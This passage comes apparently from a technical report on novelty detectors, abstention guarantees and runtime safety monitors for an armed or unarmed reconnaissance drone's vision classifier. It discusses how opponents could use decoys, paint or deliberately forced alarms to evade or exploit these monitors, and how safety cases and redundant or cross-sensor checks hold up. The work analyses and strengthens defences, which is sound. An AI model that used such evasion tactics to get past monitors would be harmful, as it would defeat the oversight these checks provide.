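All these guarantees require some link between an input and its correct label. In the basic versions, the input determines the label. That assumption is reasonable for illegal images, one of Goldwasser and colleagues' examples, because legality under the law they cite depends on the image itself. It fails for a decoy, because a real truck and a good plywood copy can produce the same image but require different labels. If the training set contains only real trucks, every rule that fits it will label the copy a truck, and the drone won't abstain because these rules all give the same label.

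Some versions allow a limited number of such conflicts. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, repeatedly remove groups of test inputs that are much more common in the test set than in the training data. Their limit on the share of test inputs that the system accepts and mislabels is

λ_test + (λ_train + e)/η + ε

Here η is the permitted false alarm rate, e is the lowest training error of any rule in the class, and ε is a small margin. The two λ values are the test and training errors of the rule that does best on both sets together. If 5% of the test images show perfect decoys of trucks and that rule labels real trucks correctly, λ_test is at least 5%, so the decoys count in full toward the limit.

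Ordinary labelling errors can weaken the bound even more. If λ_train and e are both 1% and η is 5%, the middle term alone is 40%. A better method can't remove this problem entirely, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the best rule has an error rate of 1% on both sources, no method can guarantee that errors and false alarms both stay below 3.5%.

The true rule must also belong to the assumed class of rules, and no rule limited to the drone's four labels can be right about a combine harvester. The developers could instead ask whether the image shows an army truck, so that "no" is the correct answer for the harvester. They would still have to assume that some rule in the class answers correctly for vehicles they have never photographed.

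A batch of test images is easier to obtain, since the developers can save images from earlier flights, but the opponent may repaint its trucks before the next flight. The methods that need no batch learn from correct labels as they go. Blanchard and colleagues extend their results to systems that learn the label only after answering. Their motivating example is a processor that predicts which branch a program will take and soon receives the correct answer, whereas a drone that follows a decoy may never receive the correct label.

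### When the opponent wants the system to abstain

Much of this theory treats abstention as harmless. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies the idea behind Rejectron to control, an approach close to runtime assurance. The system learns to act from recordings of an expert. Each action is checked by a small set of validators, which are other policies that fit the same recordings, and the system stops at the first disagreement. It also needs recordings of what the expert encountered in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there.

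The proven guarantee is that the system rarely stops in the training environment and performs nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. For example, a car trained on dry roads pulls over in a blizzard. The guarantee doesn't count losses after the stop or limit how often the car stops in the new environment. An opponent who wants it to stop can exploit both gaps.

In the cut-off example, an opponent can force repeated abstentions. It first sends a 6.5-metre vehicle, halfway between 5 and 8 metres. If the drone then learns the correct label, the gap halves, and the opponent sends a vehicle from the middle of what remains. If the drone measures length to the nearest millimetre, this can continue for about 12 rounds, and richer classes of rules can allow many more. In the model of Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, none of these abstentions counts against the system, because the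 opponent inserted every input.

In the batch setting, the share of inputs rejected is at most the false alarm rate plus the share that the opponent changed. A similar inequality limited detection in the last section, but here it helps the defender, because the opponent cannot cause widespread abstention on inputs it doesn't control. In Kalai and Kanade's analysis, each changed input likewise adds at most α to the loss. This is acceptable if an abstention sends one image to an operator and the patrol continues.

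An abstention penalty α of 0.1 is far too low if the drone flies home after its first abstention. Changing one input in a batch of 10,000 then adds only 0.001% to the average loss but ends the patrol. Yu and Blanchard suggest that abstention could trigger a cautious default policy or a human review. As with the striped trucks, the opponent gains much less from triggering a review than from ending the patrol.

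More labelled examples also help, because they leave fewer inputs on which the fitting rules disagree, at least until the opponent changes its paint.

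## What a safety argument can rest on a novelty detector

The guarantees for systems that abstain rest on assumptions that camera images may not meet, so developers who want permission to fly a drone must state and defend their assumptions. They usually do this in a safety case, also called an assurance case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. A novelty detector can supply some of this evidence, but how much of the argument it can support depends on what the developers assume about the attacker.

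### From a hazard to a requirement

The argument starts with the hazards of the whole system and uses them to set requirements for its parts. If the hazard is that the drone descends to follow a vehicle it has mislabelled, the developers might require the classifier to stay below a certain error rate on vehicles photographed in daylight. They might also require the novelty detector to raise an alarm when conditions no longer resemble those in the tests.

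Hodge and colleagues want a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a stated false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, because asking for "a robust OOD detector" gives developers no target. For safety-critical systems, they value a low miss rate above a high AUROC, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

Meeting such a requirement doesn't make the drone safe. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe" and then use a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still cause a serious accident in the other 1%, so they recommend redundant monitoring. The drone may also cope well with an unfamiliar scene, but the safety case can't guarantee this because its evidence covers only the declared operating conditions.

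Their review hardly considers attackers. It lists cyber-attacks once, among the reasons a system's behaviour may change, and mentions adversarially altered images only as training data for one detector. Developers who followed it closely would have a good argument about chance failures but would still need a separate one about attacks.

### Aviation and defence guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists objectives for machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper. Under these objectives, applicants should test whether a model stays stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, and whether it is robust in adverse conditions, including out-of-distribution cases and difficult cases within the operational design domain, such as snow and fog. The system should also indicate how confident it is in its output. Passing these tests is only weak evidence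 that a system can withstand adaptive attacks.

EASA published that issue in March 2024, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third for the period up to 2027. EASA is developing formal rules separately. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements. A recent EASA summary still ties the evidence for an AI system to its declared operational domain, and includes robustness testing and performance monitoring.

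DIN SPEC 91527, the German standards institute's specification for monitoring AI systems in service (DIN, 2025), covers only "non-adversarial" losses of performance and leaves security monitoring for future work.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is closer to the drone's problem. It describes runtime assurance in which a decision module may check whether an input is outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the output. Testers must verify that the monitor detects in real time when the learned model is unreliable, that the system switches to the fallback promptly and reliably, and that the fallback performs the mission adequately. If the fallback is a person, testers must also consider that person's attention, fatigue and response time.

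The guidebook also warns against rewarding detection alone. If a contract pays the developers of a chemical weapons alarm only for catching attacks, training will tend to raise the false alarm rate, possibly until the alarm is useless on real missions.

For autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense guidebook cites the department's Directive 3000.09, which requires plans for testing under realistic conditions, "including possible adversarial action". This is the clearest requirement in any of these texts for testing against an opponent, but it applies to the weapon system as a whole. The guidebook gives no maximum miss rate for a monitor under attack, and it leaves cyber risks specific to AI to a forthcoming edition of another guidebook.

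### An assume-guarantee claim for the drone

An assume-guarantee claim promises a result only if a stated condition holds. Suppose the developers want to limit how often the drone follows an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a combine harvester. They choose a source Q of photographs of unfamiliar vehicles and a perturbation budget ε. Their claim is:

We assume that in each encounter with an unfamiliar vehicle, the drone receives an image x + δ, where x is a random photograph from Q and the opponent chooses δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

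Guarantee: Pr(the drone follows the vehicle) ≤ m + r

Here m is the highest acceptable miss rate under attack, and it must be at least the share of photographs that an attacker can get past the detector with some permitted change. The term r is the upper limit on the chance that the switch or the fallback fails after an alarm. The drone can follow the vehicle only if the detector misses it or one of these failures occurs, so the chance that the drone follows the vehicle is at most m + r. If m is 5% and r is 0.1%, the limit is 5.1%.

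| Part of the claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The switch and fallback fail at most a share r of the time | proofs and conventional tests |
| The detector misses at most a share m under attack | a certificate, if one is strong enough at the working threshold |
| The photographs come from Q | assumed, although the opponent chooses which vehicle to send |
| No pixel value changes by more than ε | assumed |

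Current detectors provide little support for a small m. Test attacks can refute a value of m but can't prove one. They have already ruled out an m of 5% for ROSS, the smoothing detector, on the images tested with a budget of 4 brightness steps. A pixel-budget certificate could prove a value of m, but ProoD's certificates gave no useful limit on the miss rate.

The drone also can't check the two assumptions in flight, because it never sees the original photograph. The absence of an alarm is no evidence that the opponent has stayed within the budget, since a large enough change can make a harvester's image identical to a truck's.

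An assumption about the weather is easier to check than one about the opponent. If the safety claim holds only in light rain, the drone can carry a rain sensor, and nobody controls the rain to fool the sensor. Developers can enforce part of the assumption about the opponent by signing the camera's images, but this doesn't protect against paint applied to objects in the scene.

If a is the chance that the assumption fails in an encounter, and the drone might follow the vehicle every time it fails, the overall limit is

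a + (1 − a)(m + r)

If *a* is 20%, the limit rises from 5.1% to 24.1%. Past flights are a poor guide to *a*, because the opponent may paint every truck after learning how the detector works, even if the developers saw no painted vehicles in 500 flights. Better evidence would come from outside the detector, for example from captured vehicles or people reviewing recordings of flights that raised no alarm.

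### The value of a second monitor

Adding a second monitor seems an obvious way to lower m. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of the opponent's vehicles, and either alarm is enough to send the drone home. The chance that both miss is

Pr(first misses) × Pr(second misses, given that the first has missed)

| Relation between the monitors | Second misses when first has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
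| Independent | 10% | 1% |
| Partly dependent | 50% | 5% |
| One manipulation defeats both | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the second monitor adds nothing. Ordinary tests can't show which row applies against an opponent. If each monitor misses 100 of 1,000 accidental outliers and both miss the same 10, they appear independent, but an attacker can look for a manipulation that defeats both. For example, the attack on *TriScore* also evaded five other detectors at least 99% of the time. If the drone's monitors were related in the same way, they would both miss at least 9.9% of the vehicles.

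The 10% limit also holds only if each monitor misses no more than 10% under attack. If 10% is the ordinary miss rate and one manipulation raises it to 90% for both monitors, between 80% and 90% of the manipulated vehicles will get past both.

A second monitor also makes it easier to force an alarm, because the opponent needs to trigger only one of them. If the monitors are independent and each has a false alarm rate of 5%, together they flag 9.75% of familiar vehicles. Requiring both to raise an alarm lowers this to 0.25%, but then 19% of unfamiliar vehicles pass, because a miss by either monitor is enough.

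Monitors are more likely to fail separately if they have less in common. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are part of the perception model, from wrappers, which are separate programs around it. They note that a filter's performance is closely tied to the perception model's, while a wrapper gives independent predictions. This independence is limited against an attacker if the wrapper and the perception model read the same camera image.

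### Checks across sensors, frames and physical facts

A consistency check looks for combinations of measurements that a real truck wouldn't produce. For a camera pointing straight down, an object of length L at distance h spans about f · L/h pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 and the drone is 100 metres up, an 8-metre truck spans 80 pixels. A one-tenth scale model on the road spans only 8 pixels, so the drone can reject it even if it otherwise looks exactly like a real truck.

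A full-size outline of a truck painted on the road would pass this check, but the drone can also test whether the object has any height. If it flies 20 metres sideways, points on the road shift by 200 pixels in the image. The roof of a truck 3 metres high is 97 metres from the camera, so it shifts by 206 pixels. The painted outline shifts by 200, the same as the road. Together, the two checks make a successful decoy more expensive to build, but a full-size plywood copy would still pass both.

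Checks over time look for objects that vanish and reappear, which real vehicles and signs don't do. In the *SwitchPatch* road test, the attack hid the stop sign in most frames but not all, and a program that tracked objects could flag this flickering. But the attack wasn't designed to avoid such a check, and an attacker who knew about it could optimise the pattern to hide the sign consistently. Tracking also wouldn't expose a decoy, which looks like a truck in every frame.

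Checks across sensors compare measurements that the opponent has to manipulate in different ways, such as a surface's colours and its heat. In Cofer's taxiing demonstration, repainting the centre line would not have affected the monitors that used satellite navigation and inertial sensors, though jamming could have affected the satellite signal. Neither sensor could tell a truck from a harvester, so the drone would need another way to do that.

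Opponents adapt to particular sensors, as Russia did by fitting radar lenses to its Gerbera decoys. If a drone compared camera and radar measurements, a decoy's maker would have to match both, which could make the decoy considerably more expensive.

The tests with informed attackers described earlier give mixed evidence about consistency checks. Kalita and Singh's stability check made attacks less successful but did not stop them all. The second feature detector in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* detected none of the adversarial examples once the attack targeted it too.

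In both cases, the attacker could edit everything the check used, so these results don't show how well a check between a camera and a radar would work against an opponent who controls only a truck's surface. The physical argument for such a check is good, but a safety case needs a measured miss rate. Testers could measure it by giving an attacking team the exact rule for comparing the sensors, letting the team build its own decoys and coverings, and counting how often these pass both sensors at once.

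The same test should count alarms that an opponent triggers deliberately. An opponent who wants to end the patrol can make the sensors disagree, for example by insulating a truck's warm engine so that the truck looks like a decoy to the thermal camera.

### Monitoring safety directly

The drone could also monitor whether it is about to do something dangerous, regardless of how unfamiliar the scene looks. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a simulated cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. They trained a small neural network to push the cart left or right, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. A run counted as safe if, for 20 steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed near the centre.

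Many of these changes produced movements very different from those in training, yet the network kept the pole upright. It performed well on average when the pole's mass changed, but tended to fail as gravity increased and at some pole lengths. A novelty alarm would have stopped the cart in many runs that were safe.

Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts the vehicle's path over the next five steps and calculates a safety margin, ρ. For collision avoidance, ρ is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the required distance. If a car must stay 0.3 metres from a wall and its predicted path comes within 0.5 metres, ρ is 0.2 metres. The monitor raises an alarm when ρ is less than C, an allowance for prediction errors. In this example, the car may continue if C is 0.15 metres but not if C is 0.25 metres, because the alarm sounds.

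The monitor sets C by adaptive conformal prediction, which compares past predictions with what happened. It counts an error when the predicted margin was too high by more than C, and then adjusts the error level δₜ that it uses to choose C:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. An error lowers δₜ and makes the monitor more cautious. Unlike the conformal calibration described earlier, this method doesn't require new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration data. Over T steps, the average error rate can exceed δ by at most (δ + γ)/(Tγ).

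Lin and colleagues used a δ of 10% and a γ of 0.005, so the excess is at most 21/T. The average error rate could reach 20.5% over 200 steps and 11% over 2,100 steps. The guarantee doesn't limit when the errors happen, and they could all fall in the few seconds when the drone is close to an obstacle. The monitor also becomes less cautious when there are no errors, because 200 steps without one raise δₜ from 10% to 20%. An opponent could wait for this before attacking.

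The monitor also saves the movements it predicted badly, trains additional predictors on them, and selects whichever predictor best suits the current movement.

Lin and colleagues tested the design on two simulated cars. The first drove through a corridor 1.5 metres wide using 21 laser range measurements, some of which the researchers removed or disturbed with noise. The second had trained on a race track with one other car and was tested with up to five. The table compares the full monitor with one that uses the predicted margin without allowing for error.

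| Unfamiliar condition | Violations predicted, no allowance | Violations predicted, full monitor | Correct alarms, no allowance | Correct alarms, full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser measurements missing | 48% | 94% | 100% | 76% |
| Strong noise in the laser measurements | 79% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| Up to five other cars | 82% | 98% | 71% | 59% |

The full monitor gave an average of 4.8 to 4.9 steps of warning, out of a possible five. It missed far fewer violations, but about four in ten of its alarms on the crowded track were false, and it had trained on examples of each condition. Without such training and with five measurements missing, the adaptive allowance alone predicted only 56% of violations. That result is a better guide to what might happen when an opponent tries something new.

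None of these tests involved an opponent, and the monitor relied on information that an opponent might be able to alter. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has the exact map, vehicle state and position of every obstacle. Missing laser measurements could disrupt the car's controller, but the monitor still received the car's true position. If a drone's monitor gets obstacle positions from the camera, a patch that hides an obstacle from the object detector also hides it from the monitor, which will calculate an ample margin and raise no alarm.

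The drone can monitor some hazards without the camera. It can measure its height above the ground with a radar altimeter, or its distance from a forbidden area with inertial sensors and a map. Paint on a truck can't change either measurement, so a striped truck can neither evade these monitors nor trigger them, which is a considerable advantage over a novelty detector. But if the hazard is that the drone follows a harvester or attacks a school bus, the safety margin depends on what the vehicle is, and the monitor needs the same perception that the opponent is trying to fool.

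### The case for keeping a novelty detector

Most unfamiliar scenes may not involve an opponent, and novelty detectors can handle some of them well. The Vanderbilt detectors caught every simulated test drive in unusually heavy rain and every painted-line attack that targeted only the driving network. An opponent who doesn't know about the detector, or lacks the skill to evade it, may therefore trigger the alarm.

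Suppose that in 1,000 flights the drone would act on a wrong label 40 times because of accidental novelty, 5 times because of an unaware opponent and 5 times because of an informed one. If the detector catches 80% of the first two groups and none of the third, it prevents 36 of the 50 errors. If it also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 950 flights, it sends the drone home unnecessarily about 48 times. The detector is then worth keeping if a wrong action does more than 1.3 times as much harm as an unnecessary return home.

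The opponent can change this result by also forcing alarms. If it forces the drone home on 500 of the 950 flights, unnecessary returns rise to about 523, and the detector is justified only if a wrong action does at least 14.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary return. A wrong action by an armed drone almost certainly does that much harm. For an unarmed drone, the operator review suggested for striped trucks would make each alarm less harmful.
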